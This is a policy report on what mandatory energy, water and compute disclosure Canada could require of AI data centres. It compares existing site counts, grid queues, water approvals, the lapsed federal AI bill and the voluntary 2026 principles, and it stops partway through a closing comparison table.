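# Mandatory disclosure by data centres running AI: what Canada could require and how other countries do it

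## What data centres can be asked to disclose

A data centre is a building, or a set of buildings sharing power and cooling, that houses servers, storage and network equipment. Banks, hospitals, governments and telephone companies have depended on them for decades. More recently, firms have built much larger ones to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models, and the largest use as much electricity as a city. Some governments now require these firms to report their resource use or computing power. Canada has no such national law, but it adopted voluntary principles in September 2026.

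There are two kinds of disclosure rules for data centres. Facility reporting covers a site's energy, water, emissions and equipment. Compute reporting covers computing capacity, large training runs (the long computations that produce an AI model) and the customers who rent computing power. One building can be subject to both, but usually different firms hold the two kinds of information and different public bodies want them.

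### What the building contains

Most of a data centre's floor holds racks of servers, with storage drives and network equipment beside them. This equipment uses roughly half or more of the centre's electricity, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026). Most of the rest goes to cooling, because chips turn the power they draw into heat. Batteries and diesel generators provide backup power during outages.

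An enterprise data centre serves the organisation that owns it. A colocation centre rents space, power and cooling to customers who install their own servers. In a cloud data centre, the provider owns the servers and customers use them over a network. "Hyperscale" refers to size. According to the Congressional Research Service, industry analysts use the word only for sites with at least 5,000 servers and more than 100 megawatts (MW) of power, about what 80,000 US households need.

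There is less agreement on how small a data centre can be. Natural Resources Canada's *Best Practice Guide for Canadian Data Centres (2024)* collects definitions from several bodies. The Canadian Standards Association starts at 100 kilowatts of computing equipment, and a US energy-labelling programme starts at a constant load of about 75 kilowatts. An early European code of conduct included small server rooms in office buildings. Whoever drafts a reporting rule has to set a minimum size, which determines whether hundreds of ordinary offices have to file.

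An AI site differs from an older storage or telecom site mainly in its chips. Ordinary servers run on central processing units (CPUs), which handle many kinds of task. AI work relies on accelerators, chips built for the arithmetic used in training and running AI models. The best known are graphics processing units (GPUs), but Google, Amazon and Meta also design their own accelerators. According to the Congressional Research Service, a typical data centre CPU in early 2025 was rated at 150 to 350 watts, and an advanced GPU at up to 700 watts. Manufacturers now sell racks of 72 GPUs. It is hard to cool chips packed this densely with chilled air alone, so operators increasingly run liquid close to them.

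Training servers and servers that answer users' requests also differ in how heavily they are used. In one experiment that the Congressional Research Service describes, eight GPUs training a large model for eight hours ran at 93% of capacity on average. The load on request-answering servers varies with demand, and they are idle much of the time. The *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) assumes 80% utilisation for training servers and 20% for request-answering servers in 2030. Two sites with identical equipment can therefore use quite different amounts of electricity. Many buildings also mix accelerators with ordinary servers, so a rule limited to "AI data centres" needs to define how much AI equipment a building must have to qualify.

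### Who holds the facts

The largest AI sites tend to involve several firms. At the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, the energy company Lancium found the land and provides the power infrastructure, and Crusoe builds the data centre (Robb, *Stargate Attracts More Funding for Texas-Sized AI Factory*, 2025). Crusoe funded the campus through a joint venture with two investment firms. The AI developer OpenAI leases its capacity from Oracle and has no lease with Crusoe, according to Futuriom's *Crusoe* (2025). Oracle owns the chips, according to Epoch AI's profile *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (updated November 2026).

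Canadian sites follow the same pattern on a smaller scale. In Cambridge, Ontario, a joint venture of Related Digital, TowerBrook Capital Partners and Ascent is developing a data centre, and CPP Investments (2025) and Deutsche Bank each lent half the money for a 54 MW expansion. The American cloud firm CoreWeave leases and operates the site, and the Toronto AI company Cohere is a customer there, according to Baxtel's industry directory page *CoreWeave*. Under a separate June 2026 agreement, Cohere will run its models on Bell Canada's infrastructure. Bell provides the data centre and the network, Buzz HPC the computing service, and Hypertec the hardware, according to Telecompaper's *Bell, Cohere, Hypertec, Buzz HPC partner to boost sovereign AI*.

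Each of these firms has different information. The operator, meaning the firm that runs the building, receives the electricity and water bills and buys the generator fuel. The cloud provider knows how many accelerators it has installed and who rents them. Only the developer knows for certain what a given computation was for and how large it was. Natural Resources Canada notes that colocation operators in Europe have particular trouble reporting computing capacity and data traffic, because they do not have that information. A law that puts every duty on "the data centre" would therefore fall on a firm that can report electricity use but perhaps nothing else. Drafters have to name the firm responsible for each duty, whether they require the operator to collect figures from its tenants or require each firm to report what it knows.

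### Energy and water

The IT load is the electrical power drawn by the computing equipment alone, in megawatts. Over a year it adds up to an amount of energy, and the industry's standard measure of efficiency compares that amount with the energy used by the whole site. This measure is power usage effectiveness, or PUE:

PUE = total energy used by the facility ÷ energy used by its computing equipment

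A PUE of 1.0 would mean that all of a data centre's electricity reached the computers. At 1.25, for every kilowatt-hour the computers use, another quarter of a kilowatt-hour goes to cooling, fans and electrical losses.

A site with a total demand of 100 MW might run at 80% of that on average. A year has 8,760 hours, so the site would use 100 × 0.8 × 8,760 = 700,800 megawatt-hours, or about 701 gigawatt-hours (GWh). If its PUE is 1.25, the computers would use about 561 GWh of that (701 ÷ 1.25), and cooling and other overhead would use the remaining 140 GWh.

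For water the corresponding measure is water usage effectiveness, or WUE:

WUE = litres of water used in a year ÷ kilowatt-hours used by the computing equipment

At a water usage effectiveness (WUE) of 1.8 litres per kilowatt-hour, the example site would use about 1.01 billion litres of water a year. Natural Resources Canada gives 1.8 as the average, but that figure comes from a 2016 US report, and cooling has changed since then. At a tenth of that rate, the same site would use about 101 million litres a year, so knowing a site's size is not enough to work out its water use.

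The "100 MW" figure is also ambiguous. Announcements may refer to the whole site's demand, the computing equipment it can serve, or the grid connection the developer has requested. Smith and colleagues estimate that US data centres use only around 50% of their connection capacity on average, because they build in large reserves, so the 80% assumed in the example is fairly high. The table shows the results for all three meanings, using the same PUE and WUE.

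| What "100 MW" refers to | Total electricity per year | Electricity reaching the computers | Water per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole site's demand, 80% load | 701 GWh | 561 GWh | 1.01 billion litres |
| Computing equipment only, 80% load | 876 GWh | 701 GWh | 1.26 billion litres |
| Grid connection, 50% used | 438 GWh | 350 GWh | 0.63 billion litres |

The largest answer is twice the smallest, so reported "capacity" figures cannot be meaningfully added together unless the reporting form defines the term.

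PUE does not measure waste inside the servers, which is a well-known weakness. Suppose the operator of the example site replaces its servers with new ones that do the same work on 20% less energy, while the overhead stays at 140 GWh. Total consumption falls by 16%, to about 589 GWh, yet PUE rises from 1.25 to 1.31. A regulator who collected only the ratio would conclude that the site had become less efficient. Requiring operators to report the two energy figures used to calculate PUE would solve this with little extra work, because they already have both.

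A meter at the grid connection would miss power generated on site, such as that from Abilene's own gas-fired plant. ISO's *Information technology — Data centres key performance indicators — Part 2* (2026), the current international standard for PUE, has updated requirements for on-site generation and for energy that an operator cannot measure. It sets no targets, so a government that wants a minimum standard has to write its own.

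Water figures depend on what the operator counts. Withdrawal is all the water a site takes in, and consumption is the part it does not return, mostly because the water evaporates. ISO's *Information technology — Data centres key performance indicators — Part 9* (2022) defines usage as water taken in minus water returned, over at least twelve months. Not all firms follow it. Koomey looked at the twenty largest operators in *Reviewing fleet average onsite water and infrastructure energy efficiency*, a 2026 review that Amazon Web Services funded. Seven published no water usage effectiveness (WUE) figure. Of the rest, some reported withdrawal, others reported consumption, and some did not say which they used. Operators also almost never say how much of their water is recycled wastewater, which matters to a town short of drinking water.

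Energy and water use should be reported together because an operator can often reduce one by increasing the other. Evaporating water removes heat efficiently, so a site that cools this way can use less electricity, while a dry-cooled site with an excellent water usage effectiveness (WUE) may use more. European regulators also collect indicators on matters such as waste heat and renewable energy.

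### Computing capacity

A FLOP is one floating-point arithmetic operation, such as multiplying two numbers that may have fractional parts. Engineers measure hardware speed in FLOP per second and the size of a training run in total FLOP. A compute threshold is the amount, in either unit, above which a reporting duty applies.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that the Abilene site has 824 MW of IT power and the computing capacity of about 1.02 million Nvidia H100 GPUs, which analysts use as a yardstick. That is roughly 2 × 10²¹ operations per second on 8-bit numbers. A chip performs fewer operations per second on more precise numbers, so a threshold that doesn't state the precision is ambiguous.

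Megawatts are a poor substitute for these units. The Congressional Research Service cites an International Energy Agency estimate that GPUs did at least 100 times more work per watt in 2023 than in 2008. An operator can therefore multiply a site's computing capacity without using more electricity by replacing old chips with new ones. Converting megawatts into training time also requires assumptions about the chips and how fully they are used.

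### Four things a rule can cover

Under public disclosure, anyone can read the data for each named site. Under regulator-only disclosure, a public body receives the data but may not publish them for individual sites. The right choice depends on what the data are for, which differs across the four things a government might ask about.

**A proposed project's expected effects.** Utilities and grid operators need to know, years ahead, how much power a site will draw, whether its demand will coincide with the system's peak and whether it can cut back when supply is short. They also need to know if the developer has applied for a connection elsewhere, because a project with applications in three places can be mistaken for three projects. Climate XChange, which publishes policy toolkits for US states, adds expected water withdrawals, backup generators and noise to the list, which concern water authorities,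 air-quality regulators and local planners. Residents have a strong claim to see most of this information, since they can object only before construction. But these are forecasts, and a developer that has not yet signed a tenant may not know what equipment the building will hold.

**A running site's energy and water.** Energy and water use are the core of facility reporting, but a single annual total is not enough for everyone who needs the data. Grid planners need hourly demand. Water authorities need monthly volumes by source, because a site with modest annual use may take most of its water in a dry August. An annual figure is enough for climate accounts if it separates grid power from fuel burned on site. In the example above, every 100 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour of electricity supplied adds about 70,000 tonnes to annual emissions. National statisticians need the data too.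 Without meter readings for the whole industry, Smith and colleagues model US consumption from equipment shipments, and their range for 2030 is 521 to 843 terawatt-hours. Annual totals for named sites are well suited to publication, but hourly demand may reveal sensitive information about a firm's business, so it is easier to defend requiring its disclosure only to the regulator.

**Computing capacity and large training runs.** These disclosures would serve AI safety and, to some extent, national security. The amount of computation used to train a model is a rough guide to what the model may be able to do, and a developer can estimate it before training starts, when the model can't yet be tested. A public body responsible for AI safety could use the reports to decide which developers to question and which models to examine. Developers treat the size and timing of their training runs as trade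 secrets, so the case for disclosing them only to a regulator is stronger than it is for water or annual electricity use.

**Customers.** Someone who wants to train a dangerous model, or to get around restrictions on buying advanced chips, can rent computing power without owning a data centre. Security agencies may therefore want cloud providers to verify who their large customers are and to report certain ones. Publishing a customer list would expose lawful clients and do little for grid planning or the environment, so this information should go to a regulator or a security agency.

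The two kinds of reporting are not fully separate, because a site's electricity use can reveal roughly how much computing capacity it has. At a PUE of 1.25, the 100 MW site in the example can power 80 MW of computing equipment. At Abilene's ratio of power to chips, that is about 99,000 H100-equivalents. A competitor who knows a site's published electricity figure and roughly which chips it uses can make the same estimate, so operators have some reason to call even energy data commercially sensitive. This objection is weaker for the very largest sites, because outsiders may already be able to estimate their capacity. Epoch AI did so for Abilene using satellite and drone images, a model of the cooling equipment, company statements and regulatory filings.

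## What is known about Canada's data centres without a reporting rule

To find out how many data centres Canada has, or how much electricity and water they use, a Canadian official has to combine journalists' counts, grid operators' lists, local approvals and company statements. These sources show reasonably well where the sites are and how large developers want new ones to be, but they give a poor picture of how much electricity and water operating sites use and contain hardly anything about chips.

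### Counting the sites

In April 2026 the business news outlet The Logic published what is probably the most thorough public count, *We found every data centre in Canada* (Hemmadi, Reevely and colleagues, 2026). The reporters combined public and private databases, regulatory filings and company statements, and found 309 data centres, 112 of them in Ontario. The total includes operating and proposed sites, and they do not say how many are running. They sorted sites by use, such as AI, storage or cryptocurrency mining, but had to mark many in Alberta and Quebec as "unknown". They also left out details of proposals that looked too sketchy.

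The Canada Energy Regulator, a federal agency, has a lower figure. Its *Energy demand from data centers is steadily increasing* (2024) estimated that 239 data centres were operating in October 2024. The agency credits Data Center Map, a private directory, on its maps, so the official count seems to depend on that directory's listings.

The Logic counted 309 sites and the regulator counted 239, partly because the counts date from different times and partly because The Logic included proposals. S&P Global's *Canada prepares for increased electric loads as country attracts data centers* gives the regulator's figures by province, with 105 sites in Ontario and 57 in Quebec. The Logic found 112 in Ontario and nearly 60 in Quebec, so most of its 70 extra sites are elsewhere, and many are probably proposals in Alberta.

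Counts also depend on what the counter treats as one data centre. Fifteen of Ontario's 112 are banks of servers in a single building on Toronto's Front Street, where telecom, finance and cloud firms connect their networks. Counting buildings instead would give at most 98. CoreWeave and the French cloud firm OVHcloud each have their own data centre in the Cambridge facility that Ascent runs, so one address could produce one, two or three entries. The minimum size for inclusion also affects the count. The Council of Canadians, a campaign group, puts the number on the Canadian side of the Great Lakes region alone at up to 340, more than The Logic found in the whole country, which a lower size limit might explain.

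Estimates of capacity differ more widely. *Data centres in Canada*, an article by Williams, Hulecki and colleagues for the law firm BLG, gives 1.4 gigawatts (GW) of live capacity in September 2025, against 40.6 GW in the United States a few months later. It gives no source or method for the Canadian figure. S&P Global cites a 2024 estimate by the market research firm Mordor Intelligence of 0.75 GW, growing to 1.16 GW by 2029. If both estimates are right, Canada passed the level forecast for 2029 about four years early, but the two firms may have measured different things.

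Even if the 1.4 GW figure is correct, an official can't work out from it alone how much electricity data centres use. Annual consumption is about 6 terawatt-hours if the figure refers to grid connections that operators use at 50% on average, but about 12 terawatt-hours if it refers to computing equipment running at 80% load with a PUE of 1.25.

### Alberta's grid queue

Grid operators learn about large projects early because developers have to apply for a connection. The Alberta Electric System Operator (AESO), which runs the province's grid, publishes a list of these applications. The list is one of the few public sources on planned data centres that do not depend on developers' press releases. It also shows that an application can be weak evidence that a project will be built.

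| Stage | Projects | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Requests in hand, September 2025 | 33 | 20.7 GW |
| Requests the operator judged viable | 15 | 4.8 GW |
| Projects with an initial assignment | 3 | 1.2 GW |
| Projects with signed contracts | 2 | 1.2 GW |

The first two rows come from Hemmadi and colleagues, and the third from AESO's *Data Centre Update September 2025* (2025). The Logic's April article still mentions three approved projects, but AESO lists only two with signed contracts, GLDC Load (970 MW) and the first phase of the Keephills Data Centre (230 MW).

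The requests came to almost 15 times Canada's estimated live capacity. The signed contracts cover about 6% of them, but AESO had capped the total at 1.2 GW to protect the grid, so even viable projects had to wait. The drop from 20.7 GW to 4.8 GW is therefore the better measure of how speculative the queue was. Nieboer reports in *Alberta's 1,200 MW data center allocation* that, to win a share, a developer needed finished engineering studies, control of the land and a financial deposit.

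The largest request on the list was for 1.9 GW, about as much power as Alberta's biggest power station produces, in a planning area west of Red Deer. The Logic asked officials in the two nearest counties about it. Ponoka's chief administrator said the project was in Clearwater County, but Clearwater's economic development officer had never heard of it. The reporters found nothing about the project beyond one line in AESO's spreadsheet, and left it out of their analysis.

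AESO's list gives few details about each project. Its entries on Interconnection.fyi, a site that tracks connection queues, show a project name, a county, a status and a size band such as "250+ MW". The later phases of GLDC and Keephills are listed separately, so one campus can appear more than once. At least four requests, each in a different district, share the label "MPC", which may refer to a single developer, but readers cannot tell from the entries. AESO acknowledged in *Data Centre Staged Energizations* that it received "numerous enquiries" about changes to the data centre entries after it published its November 2025 list.

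The list also leaves out projects that do not plan to connect to the grid or have not yet applied to do so. The province's best-known proposal, the Wonder Valley campus backed by the investor Kevin O'Leary, was not among the 33. The Logic's map shows it at more than 7 GW, about five times Canada's estimated live capacity.

Private trackers have tried to supply the missing information. FlossyPurse Studios' *Alberta data centres, tracked* (2026) checks whether each announced project has a secured site, county approval, power plant approval and a grid allocation, and whether construction has started. By October 2026, requests to the grid had grown to 26.8 GW, but only six of the 38 announced projects were built or under construction. *Alberta Woman Maps Out the Facts About Power-Hungry Data Centres* (MacPherson, 2026) describes a resident's map showing that the proposed AI sites would need more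 than 100 times the electricity that the province's existing data centres use. The official list may become more informative. The Logic later reported a plan that would require projects supplying their own power to have local zoning approval to stay on AESO's list for such projects.

Ontario also has a queue of data centre projects, which had asked for more than 6,500 MW by December 2025, almost 30% of the province's 2024 peak demand, according to Torys' *How are provincial energy regulators and operators navigating increasing demand* (2025). Four months later, Hemmadi and colleagues saw no rush of very large AI proposals in Ontario. Either developers had not announced much of that demand, or a good part of it was as speculative as Alberta's.

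### What water approvals show

Local approvals can provide a figure for a named site, but it tends to be the maximum allowed. Microsoft is building a data centre in Etobicoke, in the west of Toronto, that has approval to use up to 40 litres of water per second for cooling, or 1.2 billion litres a year, according to Bluedot Living's *Is AI Coming for Your Water*. The site would use that much in a year only if it drew the maximum every second.

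Microsoft's Etobicoke data centre will almost certainly not draw its full 40 litres per second all year. Microsoft says in *Building AI infrastructure the Community-First way in Canada* (2026) that its Ontario and Quebec data centres use water for cooling less than 5% of the year. At the full rate for 5% of the year, Etobicoke would use about 63 million litres. Microsoft's roughly 100 data centre complexes worldwide used 10.4 billion litres in 2024, or an average of about 104 million litres each, according to internal figures in The Star's *Microsoft pledged to save water* (2026). The 63 million litre estimate therefore looks much more plausible than one based on year-round use at the full rate. Meter readings can't confirm this yet because equipment installation and testing are scheduled to continue through autumn 2027, according to Microsoft's *Etobicoke Construction Update*.

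The Vaughan site will need only about half an Olympic swimming pool of water a year, according to Stockwatch's *FP/wire say Microsoft has big Cdn data centre plans* (2026), which summarises an April 2026 Financial Post report. That is roughly 1.25 million litres, a thousandth of Etobicoke's annual legal maximum, though comparing a forecast with a maximum shows very little about how the two buildings differ. The forecast is also very low for the site's size. DC Hub's *Microsoft Vaughan Ontario*, an entry in a commercial registry, gives the site 40 MW. If that is computing load running at 80%, half a pool a year works out at under 0.005 litres per kilowatt-hour, about 1/400 of the 1.8 average that Natural Resources Canada gives. The design may use that little water, or the forecast may cover only an early phase. An official would need the yearly water-meter reading and the site's electricity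 use to find out.

Nanaimo, in British Columbia, handled this better. *City imposes water restrictions on future data centre in Nanaimo*, published by The Discourse, reports that the city and the developer, a numbered Ontario company, agreed to limit the site's water use to 0.8 litres per second averaged over a year and 6.5 litres per second in any one minute. The yearly limit comes to about 25 million litres. Multiplying out the peak rate alone, as with Etobicoke, would have given 205 million.

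Regional forecasts are less reliable. Carol Davidson, a Richmond Hill councillor, calculated that existing and proposed data centres in three cities north of Toronto would use 22 million litres of water a day, enough for 100,000 residents. The figure in the headline of Kassam's article reporting this, *York Region's data centres are on track to consume 200 million litres*, is about nine times too high. At 200 million litres, each of those residents would be using 2,000 litres a day.

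Sometimes the data centre does not hold the water approval itself. For Wonder Valley, Alberta issued a preliminary certificate for up to 24 million cubic metres of water a year, more than twice what Microsoft used worldwide in 2024. The Environmental Law Centre, an Alberta charity, found that the municipality holds the certificate and that it covers industrial and commercial users across an industrial park, so it does not show how much of the water the data centre would take. An environmental assessment will not show this either, because the province decided that the project did not need one.

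Residents may also have trouble finding out what a municipality does know. In Water Canada's *Dr. Anne Pasek pulls back the curtain on data centre water demands*, Anne Pasek, who studies the industry's environmental effects at Trent University, advises communities to resist developers' non-disclosure agreements. Pasek also wants them to ask for total water volumes, since a site can be very efficient and still take more water than a small town can spare.

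### What companies leave out

Microsoft has published more about its Canadian sites than many operators, and its documents show what voluntary reporting tends to omit. The April 2026 statement describes "relatively low projected water withdrawals" but gives a volume only for rainwater, about 1.5 million litres a year across the company's Canadian systems. The further transparency Microsoft promises there concerns jobs and local suppliers. According to a Microsoft fact sheet (2025), on days above 29.4°C, water passes through the cooling system two to five times, some evaporates, and most of the rest goes to the sewer. The fact sheet gives no figures for power, water use or number of chips at any site. It links to efficiency ratios for operating data centres, but readers can't convert these to litres without knowing how much energy the data centres use.

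Other companies offer comparisons. At a July 2026 news conference, a Meta executive claimed that the company's planned 1 GW site north of Edmonton would use less water than a typical Alberta golf course, according to The Canadian Press' *Keeping cool* (2026). This may well be true, but a water authority can't plan without knowing how much water the site would use, from what source and in which months.

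Corporate sustainability reports cover the whole company, usually across many countries. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, published a review of reports by Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Digital Realty and Equinix. The reviewers found that the companies chose different statistics, which made the results hard to combine or compare. The reports also did not consistently count the water that power stations use to generate the data centres' electricity. One laboratory estimated that in the United States in 2023, this was about 12 times the water that data centres used directly for cooling.

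Secrecy is one reason for the gaps. *Data's dark, thirsty side*, an article in National Magazine, reports that Microsoft and Meta have declined to give detailed water figures, saying they are proprietary. Another reason is that some operators don't have the figures. The article cites a 2024 survey by the Uptime Institute, an industry body, in which only 43% of operators collected water data. The rest would have to start measuring their water use before they could report it.

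### Chips and what they are used for

Neither The Logic's count nor Microsoft's Canadian documents give the number of accelerators at any site. Outsiders can try to estimate it from a site's power capacity. At the Abilene campus's ratio of chips to megawatts, the 54 MW expansion in Cambridge would hold the equivalent of about 67,000 Nvidia H100s. This assumes that all 54 MW is computing load and that the chips are as efficient as Abilene's, and either assumption could be wrong. Bell's planned 300 MW site in Saskatchewan is harder to estimate because one of its tenants, Cerebras, designs its own chips. The method doesn't work for the country as a whole, because most existing sites store data or connect networks, and nobody has published how much of the 1.4 GW serves AI.

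Less is known about what the chips are used for. Cohere, which has $240 million in federal funding, is the main tenant in Cambridge, but that doesn't show how much of the site is used to train new models and how much to answer users' requests. Many of the largest proposals have no announced customer.

The table shows what the public can find. Utilities and governments also hold some data that they don't publish, and federal pollution and greenhouse gas reporting can cover data centres that burn a lot of fuel.

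| Item | Known or unknown | Source | Per site? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number and location | Estimated; counts differ | Hemmadi and colleagues; Canada Energy Regulator | Yes, in The Logic's count |
| National live capacity | Estimated; method not given | Williams and colleagues; S&P Global | No |
| Capacity of a site | Partly known; "MW" has several meanings | Company statements; DC Hub | Often |
| Planned grid demand | Known for applicants in Alberta, but often speculative | AESO | Yes, with little detail |
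| Electricity used | Mostly unknown | Meters that utilities and operators hold | Rarely public |
| Water allowed | Known for some sites, as a ceiling | Local approvals, as in Etobicoke and Nanaimo | Sometimes |
| Water used | Mostly unknown | Company forecasts and worldwide totals | Rarely |
| Emissions from fuel burned on site | Partly known | Federal reporting | Larger emitters only |
| Installed accelerators | Unknown | Outside estimates from power | No |
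| Use of accelerators (training or answering requests) | Unknown | None | No |
| Customers | Known for a few sites | Company announcements; Hemmadi and colleagues | Sometimes |

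## Why Canada has no mandatory rule

Canada has no mandatory rule mainly because the federal government wants companies to build data centres quickly and has chosen to rely on their voluntary commitments. Its AI minister also argues that electricity is a provincial responsibility. Parliament considered an AI bill between 2022 and 2025, but the bill would not have required data centres to report their resource use, so its failure does little to explain the lack of a rule.

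### The AI bill that died in 2025

In June 2022 the federal government introduced Bill C-27, which combined new privacy laws with the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. *Canada's Blind Spot*, an article by the government-relations consultancy StrategyCorp, describes the Act as the country's most significant attempt to regulate AI. The bill died in January 2025, when prorogation ended the session of Parliament.

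The Act dealt with AI systems and the harm they might do to people. Its main duties would have fallen on firms responsible for "high-impact" systems, a category the government would have defined later by regulation. These firms would have had to assess the risks of harm and biased output, take steps to reduce them, keep records and publish a plain-language description of the system. Harm meant physical or psychological injury, property damage or economic loss suffered by a person. The definition did not include heavy use of water or power, and a company that only rented out space and cooling would have had no duties. If the bill had passed, data centres still would not have had to disclose their electricity and water use.

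The Act might have led to a little compute reporting. Barry Sookman, a technology lawyer and a critic of the bill, described it in testimony as an outline that left everything to regulation (House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology, *Evidence, Number 041*, 2026). The government could perhaps have used that freedom to define high-impact systems partly by the computation used to train them. Even then, the records would have covered a developer's models, not how many chips each building held or who rented them.

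Sookman also objected that the bill regulated the technology instead of its uses and left firms unsure what the rules would cover. Facility reporting doesn't raise those problems, because a government can require electricity and water figures without regulating AI.

The government has since revived the privacy part of the package. AI minister Evan Solomon tabled a new privacy bill on 15 June 2026 and appeared before the same Commons committee that day. Gabriel Ste-Marie, a Bloc Québécois MP, asked whether an AI bill like the one in C-27 would follow. According to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Evidence, Number 045* (2026), Solomon responded by citing the job and adoption targets in the government's new AI strategy and later pointed to the privacy bill and a social media bill, but he did not promise an AI bill.

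### A strategy to build quickly

Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada published *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, "AI for All", on 4 June. The strategy presents Canada's reliance on foreign computing providers as a weakness the country must address. The government's response is to support large "sovereign" data centres, meaning ones under Canadian governance.

The federal government wants 850 MW of sovereign capacity by 2030, according to Global News' *5 things missing from Canada’s AI strategy, from timelines to job impacts*. In July 2026, Canada had about 337 MW of AI data centre capacity of any kind and more than 20 GW in planning or development, according to Global News' *Canadian government proposing ‘massive’ increase AI data centre capacity*. The sovereign target alone is about two and a half times the July 2026 total.

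Depending on what "MW" measures here, 850 MW could mean annual electricity use of about 3.7 to 7.4 terawatt-hours. The government is planning for growth but has no general system for measuring it.

The strategy promises to link new data centres with clean energy, "robust environmental standards" and benefits for local communities. But Global News found no plan for which standards would apply, or whether the government would adapt them to AI. The strategy also relies on Canada's cold climate and renewable electricity to keep cooling sustainable. York University researchers cited by Global News found that Alberta accounts for more than 90% of future AI data centre projects, and its grid has comparatively high emissions.

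A reporting law would have fitted the government's reasoning fairly well. The strategy treats public trust as a condition for wider use of AI and notes that Canada ranked 42nd of 47 countries in a survey of trust in AI systems. The government responded with legislation on privacy and online safety, but not on data centres.

The government can also get information from projects it supports by making reporting a condition of that support. In May 2026 the Government of Canada (2026) announced that it was advancing work with Telus on sovereign AI infrastructure, and Solomon told the Commons committee that Ottawa applies criteria when it chooses partners. He said three Telus sites in British Columbia would run on hydroelectricity, reuse their cooling water and heat 150,000 homes. The government can bargain as a customer too. Hemmadi reported in *Budget reveals how Ottawa plans to make data-centre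 deals* that it planned to use its buying power to encourage construction, but had not yet committed significant sums to fund projects itself.

A contract can be as binding as a law for the company that signs it. But it would not cover a privately financed campus whose owner wants nothing from Ottawa, and a company's public promises are weaker than contract terms. *Not up to code*, a Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives article on the Telus plans, argues that voluntary commitments are only as strong as a company's incentive to keep them.

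### Would a reporting rule drive investment away?

The United States has about 29 times as much live data centre capacity as Canada, on the figures given earlier, and many other countries want these projects too. StrategyCorp argues that a data centre's location decides where the capital investment, property tax revenue and skilled jobs go. Solomon has similarly said that Canada must either build this infrastructure or rent it from someone else.

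These reasons for wanting data centres in Canada don't show that a reporting duty would keep them out. The best case that it would comes from Sookman's testimony. Sookman said that Canada is not the most important market for international technology companies, and that many of them go first to countries with large markets and rules that are easy to meet. Requirements unique to Canada would therefore slow them down. Sookman had also seen contract negotiations drag on, and sometimes stop, because the parties could not agree on who would bear the risk of new AI laws.

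This evidence is about laws on AI products, where a firm may not know whether its system complies. A data centre operator can be much surer of how much electricity it uses. Sookman also told the committee that Canada could usefully copy some US state laws on AI, since companies already have to comply with them in their main market. The same reasoning would favour a Canadian reporting form based on figures that operators already file elsewhere over one with its own definitions. European data centres, for example, have had to report energy and water use since 2024.

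Reporting has costs, mainly for operators that don't yet measure their water use, but they are small compared with the cost of a large data centre. BLG (2026), a law firm that advises on such projects, says the central constraint on growth is the ability to find sites, build on them and supply them with power. A yearly form would not change the attractions BLG lists for Canada, which include its cold climate, hydroelectricity and closeness to the US market.

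Commercial secrecy is a better objection, but a government can deal with it by collecting the figures and keeping some of them confidential.

Experts interviewed by the Canadian Bar Association's National Magazine in 2025 disagreed about how much resistance a rule would meet. The magazine reported that policymakers would be reluctant to pass laws that could discourage investment. Hamish van der Ven, who studies sustainable business at the University of British Columbia, called disclosure a "relatively non-coercive form of regulation" and did not expect the industry to fight hard over figures such as fresh water use. Peter Judge of the Uptime Institute thought a good standard way to express water use had to come first. But an ISO standard for this has existed since 2022, and a law could require operators to use it.

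### Public pressure

Several people in the same article gave a simpler explanation, that few Canadians cared. Jeremy Barretto, a lawyer at Cassels Brock & Blackwell, said that demand for regulation usually comes with scarcity, and Canada has a fifth of the world's fresh water. Geoff White, who runs a consumer advocacy group, thought the issue ranked far below the race to adopt AI.

That explanation no longer holds. In June 2026 the Angus Reid Institute polled about 1,800 people and found that 68% would oppose a large AI data centre near their home, according to Global News' *What are AI data centres?*. But 46% agreed that Canada needs its own AI infrastructure, so some opponents may object to the location rather than to data centres in general. The results don't show how many people want a reporting law.

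Michael Guglielmin, a Conservative MP, used the poll to raise disclosure at the June committee meeting. The committee had heard that Canadian data centres operate without mandatory reporting of energy and water use, and Guglielmin asked Minister Solomon whether the government would consider requiring such reporting. Solomon said this was exactly the right question, but he neither accepted nor rejected a reporting law. He talked instead about provincial control of electricity and the criteria for federally supported projects.

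Many opponents of data centres have asked for more drastic measures than disclosure. The House of Commons' *Petition e-7427* calls for a federal moratorium on very large AI data centres in Alberta, along with mandatory federal environmental assessments and public hearings. The federal New Democrats want a pause on development, according to CTV News. The Ontario municipalities of Sault Ste. Marie and Oakville have already paused development locally. Green Party leader Elizabeth May's demand is closer to a reporting rule. She wants the government to tell Canadians how much power and water a project will use before it receives public money or approval, but this covers only forecasts for proposed sites.

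### What the companies agreed to report

On 3 September 2026, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada published a voluntary framework, *Canada's Responsible Data Centre Development Principles* (2026). Its five principles cover local benefits, electricity costs, water and the environment, transparency, and strategic value to Canada. The first 23 signatories include Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, Cohere, Bell and Telus. Their promises concern new data centres, including ones they use as customers, according to *AI giants sign federal pledge that Canadian data centres will bring benefits* (Hemmadi, 2026). The framework may therefore not cover the few hundred existing sites.

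Principles 3 and 4 cover reporting. Both use the word "must", but no company has to sign the principles and the government has set no penalty for breaking them.

Under principle 3, companies must measure water use and other environmental impacts and report them "using recognized standards". The principle doesn't name a standard, so operators that count water differently could each claim to follow a recognised one. A company could also publish only the ratio of its water use to its electricity use. A water authority couldn't convert that ratio to litres without knowing the site's electricity use, which principle 3 doesn't mention.

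Under Principle 4, developers must give clear information before construction on a project's expected local impacts, including power and water use, sound and emissions. Once the site is running, companies only have to "track and report on material commitments over time". A developer that forecast a demand of 100 MW in its application, without promising to stay below it, could argue that its actual electricity use was not a commitment and so did not have to be reported.

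The information must also be "independently verifiable", which is a lower standard than "independently verified". A company could meet it by keeping records that an outsider could check. Nobody has to check them, and the principles do not give anyone a right to see the meter readings.

Finally, principle 4 lets companies protect "confidential commercial information" but does not define the term or specify who decides what qualifies. Microsoft and Meta could keep withholding the detailed water figures they consider proprietary if this exception is read broadly.

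The table compares the two principles with what a workable reporting rule would need.

| Part of a reporting rule | What principles 3 and 4 provide |
|---|---|
| Minimum size | None |
| Firm responsible | "Proponents", with no division of duties between operators and tenants |
| Figures required | Expected power, water, sound and emissions; later, water use, environmental impacts and progress on commitments |
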